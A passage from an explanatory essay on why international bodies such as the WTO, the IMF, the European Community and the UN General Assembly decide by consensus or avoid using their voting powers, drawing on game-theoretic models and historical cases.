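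Vidigal's objection is strongest against a vote in the General Council, which the footnote names, and weaker against a vote by ministers. But it would be strange if the drafters had required consensus among ambassadors and then let ministers from the same governments outvote each other on the same appointment. Steptoe claims only that its reading is plausible and the better one. Because it is doubtful that governments have the power to vote on these appointments, the empty court is weak evidence of how they treat powers they clearly have.

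Steptoe found that no member had formally proposed a vote, even to test the argument. This suggests that members fear one vote would lead to many, and that governments which oppose the United States on this question want to keep their own right to object on others. In July 2008, for instance, a disagreement between India and the United States prevented a deal among all the members at a ministerial meeting.

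Holding a vote can also be difficult because members adopt the agenda of each meeting by consensus. A government that expects to lose can try to keep the subject off the agenda, as the United States once did to stop the Dispute Settlement Body from considering a complaint by Venezuela about American trade restrictions. Pan warns that even after a successful vote, the United States, the largest contributor to the WTO's budget, might try to block money for the new court and refuse to take part in its cases.

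In April 2020 some members instead set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. It had 54 members in December 2024, counting the EU's 27 states. They didn't need anyone else's permission, but the arrangement does not apply to the United States unless it joins.

### Choosing a Director-General

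Members had a much clearer right to vote on who should run the WTO. The General Council's 2002 rules for appointing a Director-General allow them to consider a vote as a last resort if they cannot agree by the deadline. They wrote these rules after a bitter contest in 1999 between Mike Moore of New Zealand and Supachai Panitchpakdi of Thailand. Neither side backed down, so the members gave each man three years in the job.

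The next serious blockage began in 2020, after Director-General Roberto Azevêdo announced that he would leave at the end of August, a year early. Members could not even agree on which of his four deputies should act in his place. In July, Gao called for a majority decision on the new Director-General, which Vidigal took to mean outvoting the United States.

Eight candidates were running for WTO director-general. Three ambassadors, led by the General Council's chair, David Walker of New Zealand, interviewed each delegation in private and asked for four preferred names in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. Between rounds they asked the candidates with the least support to withdraw. The process was much like an election, except that nobody published the numbers and the result had no legal force.

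On 28 October 2020 the three ambassadors reported that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former finance minister of Nigeria, had the best chance of winning consensus. Only the United States objected at the meeting. It preferred the other finalist, South Korea's trade minister, Yoo Myung-hee. The General Council planned to take a decision on 9 November but postponed the meeting, officially because of the pandemic.

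The members that supported Okonjo-Iweala could have asked for a vote and would very likely have won it. They waited, and the American government changed. Yoo withdrew on 5 February 2021, the Biden administration announced its support for Okonjo-Iweala the same day, and the General Council appointed her by consensus on 15 February.

Waiting left the WTO without a Director-General for six months, in the middle of a pandemic. But the American election was only days away when the United States objected, and a change of government might remove the objection without a vote. A Director-General elected over American opposition would have had to work with the United States, the WTO's largest contributor. The case suggests that governments may leave even an undisputed power unused when they expect an objection to pass, though it is unclear what they would have done if Donald Trump had won a second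 consecutive term.

### Can the WTO change its consensus rule?

Frustration with consensus grew in February 2024, when India blocked an agreement on making investment easier from being added to the WTO's rulebook. The agreement had 126 parties, including 90 developing countries, and would have imposed no obligations on India. South Africa and Türkiye later joined the objection. Van den Bossche describes the supporters' anger that one member could stop so many because of unrelated grievances. India argued that the WTO should deal with older promises to developing countries before taking up new subjects.

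The General Council debated consensus that May, and 46 members spoke. Singapore and eight others proposed "responsible consensus", meaning that governments should also consider the interests of the WTO as a whole before objecting. African, Caribbean and Pacific countries replied that Article IX does not qualify consensus in this way. They saw consensus as protection for the smallest and poorest members. The United States supported more tolerance, at least on procedural matters, but continued to block the appointment of judges.

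Ministers returned to WTO reform at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They spent a day on it, with "no meaningful outcome" according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the conference ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities.

Members' proposals since then, and shortly before, differ in how far they would limit the right to object. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, compared them in July 2026 and found that all endorsed consensus in principle. Switzerland suggested an understanding that members would not block a decision that neither affects their interests nor requires them to do anything. Argentina went further for agreements among only some members, proposing that an objector be required to explain in writing which vital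 national interest was at stake, and to prove it.

Australia proposed keeping the present standard for fundamental decisions and using a looser one for procedural matters, where only sustained opposition from an important group would block a decision. Other ideas include letting a member abstain or opt out instead of blocking, and treating silence by a set date as consent. South Centre points out that under the silence rule, a small delegation with too few people to follow every meeting can consent without meaning to.

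Every WTO member, including those that benefit most from the consensus rule, would have to accept any change to its text. The same is true of the rule that lets one member keep an agreement among others out of the WTO's rulebook. Three quarters of the members might try to adopt a new interpretation instead, but opponents would argue that it was really an amendment.

Australia also argues that members could return to voting without amending the treaty, because Article IX:1 already gives them the right to vote and the veto rests on habit. The African, Caribbean and Pacific countries reply that some 75 years of practice have made consensus the operative rule. The treaty's text supports Australia, since it still plainly requires members to vote when consensus fails, and the 1995 statement also kept that option. But the right to call a vote is of little use while governments do not want to be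 the first to use it.

The United States has suggested one use for the majority power. It wants an interpretation of WTO rules under which each government would judge for itself whether a trade restriction was necessary for its essential security, and a WTO panel would only take note of the claim. Members could adopt this interpretation by a three-quarters majority. A vote would use the power that Ehlermann and Ehring wanted members to revive, but the interpretation would weaken the WTO's judges.

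Talks resumed after the Yaoundé conference with an ambassador in charge of each subject. Third World Network reported that in July 2026 the ambassador for decision-making had 12 proposals to get through. In October members discussed papers from China, India and the United Kingdom. The WTO (2026) described a clear shift towards more substantive discussion, but members were still debating how to organise the talks. An unnamed expert quoted in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) called the October reports "soul destroying reading". Members aim to reach some kind of result at their next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

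### Quotas and votes at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that have trouble paying what they owe abroad, and it reviews the economies of all its members. Each member has a quota, a sum based mainly on the size and openness of its economy. The quota determines how much the country pays in, affects how much it can borrow, and gives it most of its votes. A country gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account, and its value depends on five major currencies. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, currently about 1,450.

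Tuvalu, which has the smallest quota, gets 25 votes from it in addition to the basic votes. The United States has about 830,000 votes, or roughly 16.5 percent of the total.

Most IMF decisions, including loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. Some financial decisions, such as setting the interest rate that borrowers pay, need 70 percent of all the votes in the Fund. The largest changes need 85 percent, including changes to quotas, the creation of new SDRs and amendments to the Fund's founding treaty, which three fifths of the members must also accept. Only the United States can block an 85 percent decision alone. To block a 70 percent decision, it needs allies with about another 13.5 percent of the votes. Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom together have more than that.

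The American veto can hold up a decision even when the American administration supports it. In December 2010 the Fund's governors, usually finance ministers or central bank heads, approved a reform that doubled quotas and gave emerging economies a larger share. The Obama administration supported it, but the package depended on a treaty amendment, which could not reach the required 85 percent of the voting power until Congress agreed. Congress did not agree until December 2015, and the reform took effect the following month.

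The governors do vote on questions like these, usually without meeting. In December 2023 they approved a further 50 percent increase in quotas, with about 93 percent of the votes in favour. The Fund's reputation for avoiding votes comes from its Executive Board, which handles daily business. Its 25 directors represent all the members. A few large shareholders have their own director, and the other countries form groups that each share one. A director who represents several countries must cast all their votes as a block, so a government that disagrees with its group cannot vote separately.

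### The sense of the meeting

Since 1946, the chair of the IMF's Executive Board, who is the managing director or a deputy, has looked for the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling formal votes, according to the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017). Rule C-10 of the IMF's regulations makes this the ordinary procedure, but any director can still demand a vote.

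The Fund calls this consensus, but at the WTO a single objection prevents consensus. The chair of the IMF Board considers how many votes the objecting directors have, and can declare a sense of the meeting over a clear objection if the directors in favour have enough votes. The Board is in effect taking a weighted vote without formally holding one. Directors have reasons to seek wider agreement and often reach it, but the rule does not require them to satisfy everyone.

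On some matters, such as loans, the Board usually adopts a proposed text. Many other discussions end with a summing-up, in which the chair describes the directors' views without naming who held them. The Fund has published a code for the words that indicate how many directors held each view.

| Directors who hold the view | Word in the summing-up |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | "a few" |
| 5 or 6 | "some" |
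| 6 to 9 | "a number of" |
| 10 to 15 | "many" |
| at least 15 | "most" |

When the chair writes "Directors" with no qualifier, a vote would comfortably reach the required majority, and all or almost all directors can accept the majority's view, though they may not all agree with it. The ranges for "many" and "most" overlap slightly, so either word can describe 15 directors.

The code is based on the number of directors, while the Board's decisions depend on their votes. Suppose a policy needs a simple majority, and the eight directors with the most votes oppose it while the other 17 support it. Under the present distribution, those eight have about 52 percent of the votes. By the code, "most" directors are in favour, but they would lose a vote by about 48 percent to 52.

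Headcount can be even more misleading when a decision needs 85 percent of the votes. If 24 directors supported a new issue of SDRs and only the American director opposed it, the proposal would fail with about 83.5 percent. The Fund therefore tells chairs to consider the voting majority as well as the headcount. For these cases the code includes phrases such as "significant minority of the Board", which refer to voting strength rather than the number of directors.

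### Do the directors' discussions matter?

If the chair can work out the result from the voting shares, it is unclear why directors speak. In *Formal governance matters*, Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025) collected all the comments that Board members made in 3,111 discussions of individual developing countries between 1995 and 2015, and compared them with data on trade, aid and the terms of later loans.

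The study concentrated on the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. These countries' interventions correlated with their trade and aid ties to the country under discussion. Their directors also referred to each other often, which suggests that they were building coalitions openly as well as in private. When these directors expressed support for market liberalisation in a country, its later IMF programmes tended to contain more liberalising conditions, such as opening up to trade or selling state companies.

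That last result is a correlation, so the directors' comments may not have caused the conditions. A heavily regulated economy might attract both more comments about liberalisation and more conditions because the directors and the Fund's staff saw the same problems. The staff might also have known before the meeting what the large shareholders wanted. Even so, the pattern suggests that Board meetings are more than a formality. Directors from powerful countries appear to use them to tell the staff what to put in the next loan, and they can do this without a vote.

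A disagreement over Pakistan became public in May 2025, during several days of fighting between Pakistan and India. On 9 May the Board completed a review of Pakistan's $7 billion programme, which released about $1 billion, and approved a new climate-related loan of about $1.4 billion. India abstained. Its finance ministry announced this, questioned whether past lending to Pakistan had worked, and warned that the money could finance terrorism across the border.

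India's director at the IMF also represents Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka, and the four countries together have about 3 percent of the votes. India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka also belong to the WTO, where any one of them can block most General Council decisions by objecting. At the IMF, all four could not stop the loan, and abstaining did not count against it, because a loan needs only a majority of the votes cast. For a decision that requires 70 or 85 percent of all the votes in the Fund, the same abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against.

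## Does the fear that outvoted states will not comply explain consensus?

When India abstained on the IMF's loans to Pakistan in May 2025, the Board could go ahead because the Fund already had the money. But many other international decisions require the outvoted states to act. If the ozone treaty's parties had outvoted China in 2007, only the Chinese government could have closed the Chinese factories.

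The fear that outvoted states will not comply offers a simple explanation for consensus. No police force can make a sovereign state carry out a decision it voted against. The other members can criticise it, withhold favours or expel it, but they cannot pass its laws or inspect its factories. The effect of a decision therefore depends on how far the outvoted states are willing to carry it out, and a majority that expects them to refuse will look for a text they can accept.

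Fear of non-compliance is too broad an explanation as it stands. Governments often carry out decisions they dislike, because they want others to do the same when the positions are reversed. It is hard to say when an outvoted government will comply and when it will defect, either by refusing to carry out the decision or by leaving the body.

### A model of voting without enforcement

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, worked this out for a simplified organisation. Its N member governments face an endless series of proposals, each of which works only if every member takes part. If they all do, each receives a benefit, B. Taking part has a low cost, θL, for some governments and a high cost, θH, for others. Governments with the low cost gain B − θL and favour the proposal, because θL is less than B. Those with the high cost lose θH − B and oppose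 it, because θH is more than B.

A government learns how much a proposal would burden it only when the proposal comes up, and it never learns the burden on the others. When the founders choose a voting rule, none knows which side it will be on in future votes, so they all want the rule with the highest average gain.

If someone could enforce the result, the members should act whenever the supporters' total gain is at least as large as the opponents' total loss. This happens once the number of supporters reaches

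q* = N × (θH − B) / (θH − θL), rounded up to a whole number.

Maggi and Morelli focus on cases where q* is more than half of the members but fewer than all, so the ideal rule is some kind of majority.

Without enforcement, an opponent can vote no, lose, and then stay out. It saves θH − B, and the proposal fails. In the model, the other members respond by never cooperating again, so the defector gives up everything it would have gained from later decisions. Call the average gain per member from each decision U(q*). The value of all the later decisions together depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a government values future cooperation against gains today. A gain at the next decision is worth δ times as much as the same gain now, a gain at the one after that is worth δ² times as much, and so on. The whole series adds up to δ/(1 − δ) times U(q*). An outvoted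 government therefore complies only if

θH − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U(q*).

Unanimity needs no such condition, because nobody ever asks an opponent to act.

### Five governments

Suppose each of five governments has a 70 percent chance of favouring any proposal, independently of the others. Supporters gain 0.5 and opponents lose 0.6 (B is 1, θL is 0.5 and θH is 1.6). The formula gives 5 × 0.6/1.1, or about 2.7, so q* is 3.

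| Governments in favour | Probability | Total gain if all five act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 2.5 |

Acting would do more harm than good if two or fewer governments were in favour. If three votes are enough, the average total gain is 0.309 × 0.3 + 0.360 × 1.4 + 0.168 × 2.5, or about 1.017. Divided among five governments, that makes U(3) about 0.203 each. Under unanimity, they would act only when all five were in favour (the last row), and the average gain would be 0.084 each. Majority rule is worth more than twice as much to every member, provided outvoted governments comply.

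An outvoted government can save 0.6 by defecting, so it complies only if its future gains are worth at least 0.6. This requires a discount factor of about 0.75 or more. At 0.75, its future gains are worth three times the average gain, or 0.61.

In Maggi and Morelli's interpretation, the discount factor, δ, depends on how patient a government is, how often the body makes decisions, and whether the government expects to still be in office for them. A government that values next year at 95 percent of this year would comply in a body that decides every five years, where δ is 0.77, but not in one that decides every six years, where δ is 0.74. A perfectly patient government with a one-in-three chance of losing office before the next decision would also defect if it did not care what its successor got.

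Raising the requirement to four votes out of five makes defection slightly more attractive. The outvoted government still saves 0.6 by staying out, and future cooperation is worth less to it because the body acts less often. The average gain falls to 0.185, and the necessary discount factor rises to 0.76. Maggi and Morelli prove that, in general, the best rule is either q* or unanimity, never a threshold in between.

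Many treaties require two-thirds or three-quarters majorities. The model allows for them only where q* is high. For example, if opponents lose three times as much as supporters gain, q* is three quarters of the members. The model does not support the idea that a higher threshold makes outvoted states more willing to comply.

### Stakes, shared interests and payments

Suppose the same five governments occasionally face a decision with five times the usual stakes, so that supporters would gain 2.5 and opponents would lose 3. Three votes would still be the ideal threshold, since gains and losses have grown in proportion. But an opponent now avoids a loss of 3 by defecting. If such decisions are so rare that they hardly change the average gain of 0.203, outvoted governments comply only if the discount factor is at least about 0.94.

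If the discount factor is 0.85, the five can decide ordinary matters by majority but need unanimity for the rare, important ones. Maggi and Morelli see this pattern in the European Union, which decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity on sensitive ones such as foreign policy and admitting new members. If decisions were perfectly enforced, high stakes alone would be no reason to use a different voting rule for these subjects.

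In the model, shared interests make majority rule easier to sustain, even though they remove most of its advantage over unanimity. Suppose the five governments always want the same thing on half of all proposals and form their views independently, as before, on the other half. The average gain under majority rule rises to 0.277, compared with 0.217 under unanimity, and the gap is small because the governments seldom block each other. However, an outvoted government decides whether to defect by comparing the 0.6 it can save now with the future cooperation it would lose, not by comparing the two rules. Because that cooperation has become more valuable, the discount factor needed to sustain majority rule falls from 0.75 to 0.68.

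Side payments also help. If supporters pay each opponent 0.1, an opponent loses only 0.5 by taking part, and the necessary discount factor falls to 0.71. With larger payments, however, supporters may vote no to collect the money. In this example, payments of 0.2 would already make a supporter better off, on average, pretending to be an opponent. Supporters must also be willing to pay after the vote, since nobody can force them to do that either. When governments care little enough about the future, unanimity remains the best they can do, even with payments.

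The ozone treaty fits this part of the theory in that its Multilateral Fund pays developing countries and its parties can decide by majority. Maggi and Morelli contrast the EU, where such transfers have grown, with the WTO, which has hardly ever used them. But the ozone parties use the money to win over opponents before they decide, as they did with China in 2007, so no opponents are left to outvote.

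### How well does the model fit real organisations?

The assumption that a proposal fails unless everyone takes part gives each outvoted government a lot of power. The assumption fits a common external tariff, because importers could avoid the tariff by bringing goods in through the one member that had not raised its rate. But cuts in HCFCs still do some good if one country refuses to make them.

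Maggi and Morelli therefore also study actions that can work with only some of the members. If governments value the future enough, the ideal rule may have three levels. With few votes in favour nobody acts, with more votes only the supporters act, and with many votes everyone must act. If governments value the future too little, only the supporters ever act, and only when there are enough of them to make it worthwhile. The general result survives, but only if those who stay out receive little of the benefit. Britain, for example, kept the pound and got few of the euro's advantages. But a country that kept producing ozone-depleting chemicals would still be protected by the ozone layer, so even a government that had voted for the limits could be tempted to cheat. This makes the fear of defection stronger than in the model.

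It is also doubtful that members would carry out the threatened punishment. If they responded to one government's defection by ending all cooperation, they would hurt themselves too, so they would have good reason to change their minds. Maggi and Morelli suggest that the members could instead expel the defector and continue cooperating without it. This would deter defection just as well and hurt the remaining members much less. The threat of expulsion may still be hard to believe when the defector is one of the largest members.

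The model treats all governments alike, but real ones differ greatly in what they would lose by leaving. Suppose one of the five governments could get 0.1 per decision from an arrangement outside the body. It would then lose only about half as much if expelled, and would comply only if its discount factor were at least 0.85. Maggi and Morelli expect that in some such cases the best rule would give a veto only to the powerful members.

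*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations, with an Application to the United Nations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extends the model to unequal states and lets them choose a compromise between full action and none. The best rule that members will obey then gives states different voting weights. This resembles the IMF's weighted voting but does not explain why WTO members have equal votes.

Changes in voting rules over time provide another test. In Maggi and Morelli's model, states that resemble the existing members apply to join a body, and the members can turn away any that would not make cooperation more valuable. The value of cooperation can therefore only grow, so a body may begin with unanimity and later move to majority rule, but it never moves back. The EU moved from unanimity to majority rule on many subjects, and the International Organization for Standardization did so in the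 1970s.

The GATT's members went the other way, from majority votes to consensus. They also admitted many states whose interests differed from those of the founders, which the model rules out. The model's result on shared interests can explain the change. With a discount factor of 0.7, the five governments in the example could sustain majority rule when they always agreed on half of all proposals, but not when they formed all their views independently. This explanation is reasonable, but a theory that can explain moves both toward and away from consensus makes a much weaker prediction.

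Comparisons between organisations give mixed results. Maggi and Morelli expect bodies with majority rules to be larger than those with unanimity, and Blake and Payton found, in Gould's summary, that larger bodies were more likely to have majority rules. But they found only mixed evidence that bodies dealing with security and economics, where the stakes are often high, preferred unanimity. Both findings come from data that count consensus as unanimity. In Gould's separate count, unanimity itself has stopped spreading and is the least common of the main rules.

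The largest gap in Maggi and Morelli's model is that it does not explain why governments keep majority powers they do not use, though it does explain why they might need everyone's agreement. Maggi and Morelli list the WTO among the organisations governed by unanimity, which fairly describes how its members usually make rules but leaves out the voting rights in Article IX. If governments knew that outvoted members would defect, they could have written a unanimity rule instead of negotiating majorities.

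### Can a body act without the losers' help?

Opponents of a decision can spend money and influence to make it fail, rather than just stay out of it. Schneider and Slantchev, in *Abiding by the Vote* (2013), give the example of trade in genetically modified crops, which the European Union restricted and the United States wanted to keep open. The United States threatened to cut off aid to African countries that regulated imports of these crops. The EU paid for projects to offset the possible loss of aid, and threatened to ban farm products from countries that grew the crops. When Egypt withdrew from an American complaint at the WTO, the United States pulled out of free trade talks with the country.

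In Schneider and Slantchev's model, each member has one unit of resources per decision and can spend it for or against a proposed action. The action succeeds if the spending for it exceeds the spending against it by at least the amount the action requires. In their main example, there are 20 members, the action requires 11 units, and each member gains or loses 3 if it happens. The total benefit is worth the resources required once 12 members are in favour. The members can organise themselves in three ways.

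In a "coalition of the willing", only those who vote yes contribute, and the opponents agree not to obstruct. A supporter can then avoid contributing by voting no, since nobody can tell it from a real opponent. To discourage this, the members must require more votes, so that a supporter who lies is more likely to block the action. The threshold must rise as support becomes more common, so the members sometimes fail to act when acting would be worthwhile.

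Under "universal burden-sharing", everyone contributes 0.55 units once the vote passes. Supporters have no reason to lie, because they would have to contribute anyway, and 12 votes is always the best threshold. But opponents must contribute to something that harms them. Schneider and Slantchev call the International Whaling Commission perhaps the clearest example, although its opt-out makes it an imperfect one.

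Both arrangements depend on the threat that cooperation will end if anyone defects, and this threat works only if governments care a great deal about the future. Their discount factor must be close to 1 if each member has a 40 percent chance of supporting an action, and still about 0.8 if the chance is 75 percent.

Schneider and Slantchev's third arrangement avoids this problem. All members give money to a neutral agent before they know the next proposal. They then vote, and the agent acts if enough of them are in favour. Suppose the agent's fee is half a percent of each member's resources and 12 votes are required. Each member must pay in about 0.68 units, leaving the agent with about 13.5 after its fee. If 12 members vote yes, the eight opponents have about 2.5 units left between them. Even if they spend all of it on resistance, the agent can still cover the action's cost of 11 units. If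 only 11 vote yes, the agent returns the money, and those 11 have slightly too little to pay for the action themselves.

Outvoted members can do nothing useful after the vote, so nobody has to threaten them. This arrangement works however little the members care about the future. It requires more resources than the other arrangements, since the agent must spend about 2.5 units just to overcome possible resistance. Members may prefer it to doing nothing even when the agent's fee takes 40 percent of their resources, if they are likely enough to support what the agent does.

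Schneider and Slantchev apply this to the IMF and the World Bank, and it explains the Pakistan loans well. India had paid its quota long before the Board discussed Pakistan, and it could not take back its share just because it disliked one loan. The arrangement suits tasks that an organisation can carry out with its own money and staff, but not tasks that depend on a government's cooperation, such as closing a factory that the government wants to keep open.

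The IMF's Executive Board rarely votes formally, and its directors often look for wider agreement than they need. Fear that outvoted states will not comply cannot be the reason, because the IMF already holds its members' money and does not need a losing government to carry out a loan to another country. If that fear were the main reason for consensus, bodies that hold their members' money should vote freely.

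### France's boycott of the European Community

In 1965 France, a large member of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU, stopped cooperating with it because of majority voting. The other five members were West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Under the Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding treaty, the six countries' ministers would begin to decide important matters such as grain prices and trade agreements by qualified majority on 1 January 1966.

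According to *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* (Danescu, 2013), France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. France's five partners had 13, enough to outvote it even without Luxembourg.

President Charles de Gaulle had already told reporters in 1962 that a foreign majority had no way to compel unwilling nations. He also worried that a majority could take apart the common farm policy, which France had worked hard to get and which suited its farmers.

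The immediate dispute was over money. In March 1965 the European Commission, which drafts the Community's proposals, linked the farm policy's funding to two changes de Gaulle disliked: an independent income for the Community and more power for its parliament over spending. Ministers failed to agree by the deadline of 30 June, and a few days later France recalled its representatives from Brussels. According to van Middelaar's *Spanning the River* (2008), de Gaulle had wanted a break. He privately called the funding dispute an unexpected pretext, and his real aim was to stop majority voting.

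France left its seat empty for more than six months. It also stayed away from the ministerial meetings of the coal and steel and atomic energy communities, according to CVCE, a University of Luxembourg archive on European integration.

The other five governments neither expelled France nor gave up on the Community. They met without France on 13 July and declared the meeting legally valid. But they took no major decisions during the boycott, and France approved the minor ones in writing. In October they announced that any solution had to respect the existing treaties. They also secretly signed a promise not to change the founding treaty, and showed the promise to the French.

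The boycott hurt de Gaulle too. French farmers depended on the Community, and they made up about a fifth of the electorate. Their largest federation, with five million members, urged people to vote against him in the presidential election that December. He had expected to win in the first round but got only 44 percent. Between the two rounds, France signalled that it would accept an invitation to talks. This resembles the way Maggi and Morelli weigh the gain from defection against the loss of future cooperation, though here French voters brought that loss to the government's attention.

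The six met in Luxembourg twice in January 1966. France asked for a guarantee that nobody could outvote a country on a matter of vital interest. The others agreed to try hard to satisfy every member in such cases, but would not give up the right to vote in the end. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, suggested limiting the talks on any such matter to three rounds. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, refused.

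The result, known as the Luxembourg Compromise, mainly recorded this disagreement. Where "very important interests" were at stake, the ministers would try to find a solution that all could adopt "within a reasonable time". France held that discussion must then continue until everyone agreed. All six noted that they disagreed about what to do if they could not reach full agreement, but that this need not stop the Community from resuming its work. Eight years later, a British minister described the document to Parliament as a practical understanding that did not formally change the treaties (Hansard 1974).

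The majority rule therefore remained formally in force, but France's partners had good reason not to use it. Danescu writes that governments often invoked the compromise, sometimes over minor issues, and made unanimity the normal practice. The text did not define a very important interest or name anyone to settle disputes about it, so each government judged for itself. The Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in July 1987, then greatly extended majority voting. Van Middelaar thinks the compromise helped the Community survive, because the members stayed together past the treaty's date for majority voting and left the question of its use for later. He disputes the common view that the compromise began two decades of paralysis.

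The crisis supports the argument about defection but only partly matches the model. Nobody had outvoted France; it left because it expected to lose future votes and because de Gaulle objected to majority voting in principle. The founders in the model also choose their rule without knowing whom it will hurt, whereas the French government in 1965 knew which of its policies was at risk.

Something similar happened at the start of the United Nations conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s. Lockwood Payton describes how the Group of 77, a group of mostly developing countries, had enough votes to control the conference and wanted to decide by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the members of the European Community refused to negotiate on those terms. Only a few rich countries had the technology to mine the deep seabed, and a treaty without the main naval and shipping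 powers would have left coastal states to defend their claims at their own expense. The developing countries accepted consensus as the normal way of working because they needed the minority to take part.

### Why keep a majority power and not use it?

The Luxembourg talks suggest that a majority may be unwilling to give up its right to vote even when it cannot safely use it, while the minority may tolerate majority voting as long as nobody applies it to something important. The body can then keep working without either side conceding the principle.

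The power to decide by majority may also be useful because a treaty's drafters cannot tell which future decisions will be sensitive. In the five-government example with a discount factor of 0.85, an opponent who stands to lose 0.6 will comply and one who stands to lose 3 will not. A yes-or-no vote does not distinguish between them, but long negotiations can, because governments have to explain what troubles them and what would satisfy them. If an objector turns out to have little at stake, the others can threaten to vote. On this view, it makes sense that the ozone treaty has governments seek consensus first and vote only as a last resort.

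This explanation works badly if governments exaggerate how much an issue matters to them, as they did under the Luxembourg Compromise. It also implies that members should still vote on minor matters, where the losers have little reason to defect. But WTO members hardly ever vote, even on waivers, which take effect without any action by an outvoted member, or on the choice of a Director-General, where the same is largely true. A powerful loser might defect in a broader sense, by withholding money or blocking something else, but this doesn't explain well why members avoid outvoting small countries that contribute little money and can do little harm.

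Governments may instead be protecting themselves from being outvoted. Van Middelaar notes that each of the six governments knew in 1966 that it could lose an important vote, and that none wanted to vote on everything just because the treaty allowed it. The governments in Maggi and Morelli's model would accept this risk, because under majority rule their gains outweigh their losses on average. Real governments may care more about avoiding one humiliating defeat than about making several modest gains. If so, they would hesitate to outvote others even if they were sure that every loser would comply.

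## Does consensus make decisions more legitimate, or hide who has power?

A government can lose a vote, carry out the decision and still believe the others had no right to overrule it. Supporters of consensus say it avoids this, because people more readily accept a decision as legitimate, meaning rightfully made, when nobody has opposed it. Critics reply that powerful governments also get their way by consensus, and that their influence is harder to see without a vote. Both could be right, since a decision may look legitimate partly because outsiders cannot tell who pushed it through.

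### What is a fair majority of states?

A majority in a national election is a majority of the voters, but a majority in the UN General Assembly may represent a minority of the world's people, because Iceland has the same vote as China. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments wrote the UN Charter, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo complained that equal voting gave each Icelander as much power as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Lockwood Payton contrasts this complaint with the view of Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, a former head of UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture. M'Bow wrote in 1978 that states, not peoples, cast these votes, and that all states are equal in law.

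Weighted voting does not settle the argument. Lockwood Payton notes that if votes were weighted by population, India, Indonesia and Brazil should have more than Britain or France. In practice, the weights are usually based on money instead. Weighting by population also makes little sense when a government does not answer to its citizens.

Governments disagree about which voting formula is fair, and those that lose a vote can always blame the formula. A text that nobody opposes would pass under any of these formulas, so governments can adopt it without agreeing on one.

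Consensus may also protect permanent minorities. People who lose an election can hope to win the next one, but some states lose the same votes every year. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution against unilateral sanctions by 131 votes to 55 and one on a "democratic and equitable international order" by 125 to 55 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2025). A year later the results were 122 to 56 and 119 to 55 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Switzerland voted no all four times, and the other opponents were probably much the same states each year. They can put up with losing because the resolutions do not bind them.

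A vote also makes public which governments lost. Without a vote, a minister whose government would have lost can describe the result at home as a compromise.

All this is plausible, but there is little evidence that consensus makes decisions more legitimate. In a 2010 description that Lockwood Payton quotes, the UN justifies the practice by saying that seeking consensus strengthens support for the Assembly's decisions. This states what the UN hopes for but doesn't measure it. Better evidence would compare how governments or citizens treat similar decisions that a body adopted by consensus and by vote, but such comparisons are rare.

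### Voting in the General Assembly since 2025

The General Assembly is a good place to look for an effect of consensus on legitimacy. Its non-binding resolutions still carry political weight, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Vorschau auf die 80. Tagung der UNO-Generalversammlung* (2025). Since few resolutions require anyone to comply, fear of non-compliance cannot be the main reason to avoid votes. Lockwood Payton suggests that governments may simply want to appear united.

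Her estimate that the Assembly adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without a vote is out of date. In the session that began in September 2024, the share was about two thirds. In the next session it was 36 percent, or 92 of the 259 resolutions adopted by 20 May 2026. The figure for the whole session is probably slightly higher, because the Assembly usually approves most peacekeeping budgets in June without a vote.

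The change is largest in the economic committee, which used to decide mostly by consensus. The table shows how many resolutions the full Assembly put to a vote, grouped by the committee that drafted them.

| Drafting committee | 2024–25 session | 2025–26 session, to 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (Second) | 8 of 40 | 41 of 41 |
| Social and human rights (Third) | 15 of 49 | 41 of 55 |
| Budget (Fifth) | 3 of 37 | 1 of 21 |
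| Legal (Sixth) | none of 16 | none of 14 |
| All resolutions listed, including others | 112 of 328 | 167 of 259 |

The increase began soon after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Before that date, the Assembly had voted on 9 of the first 32 listed resolutions in that session that did not come from a committee. It voted on 28 of the next 50.

Almost all of the increase between the two sessions came from votes in which three or fewer states were opposed. These rose from 54 to 105, while votes with at least four opponents hardly changed, from 58 to 62. The figures therefore do not mean that the Assembly has split into equal camps. One state voted against International Coffee Day, for example, and the resolution on reducing the risk of disasters, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024, passed by 181 votes to 1 a year later.

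The United States is behind much of the change. It voted against 90 percent of the resolutions that the Assembly passed by vote in 2025, according to a Japanese count cited in News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). Its government said it wanted to move away from "bloated, ideological multilateralism", as quoted in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025). In July 2026 only the United States and Israel opposed a declaration on cities, which passed by 148 votes to 2. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that the American delegate objected to passages on sanctions, finance, climate change and gender.

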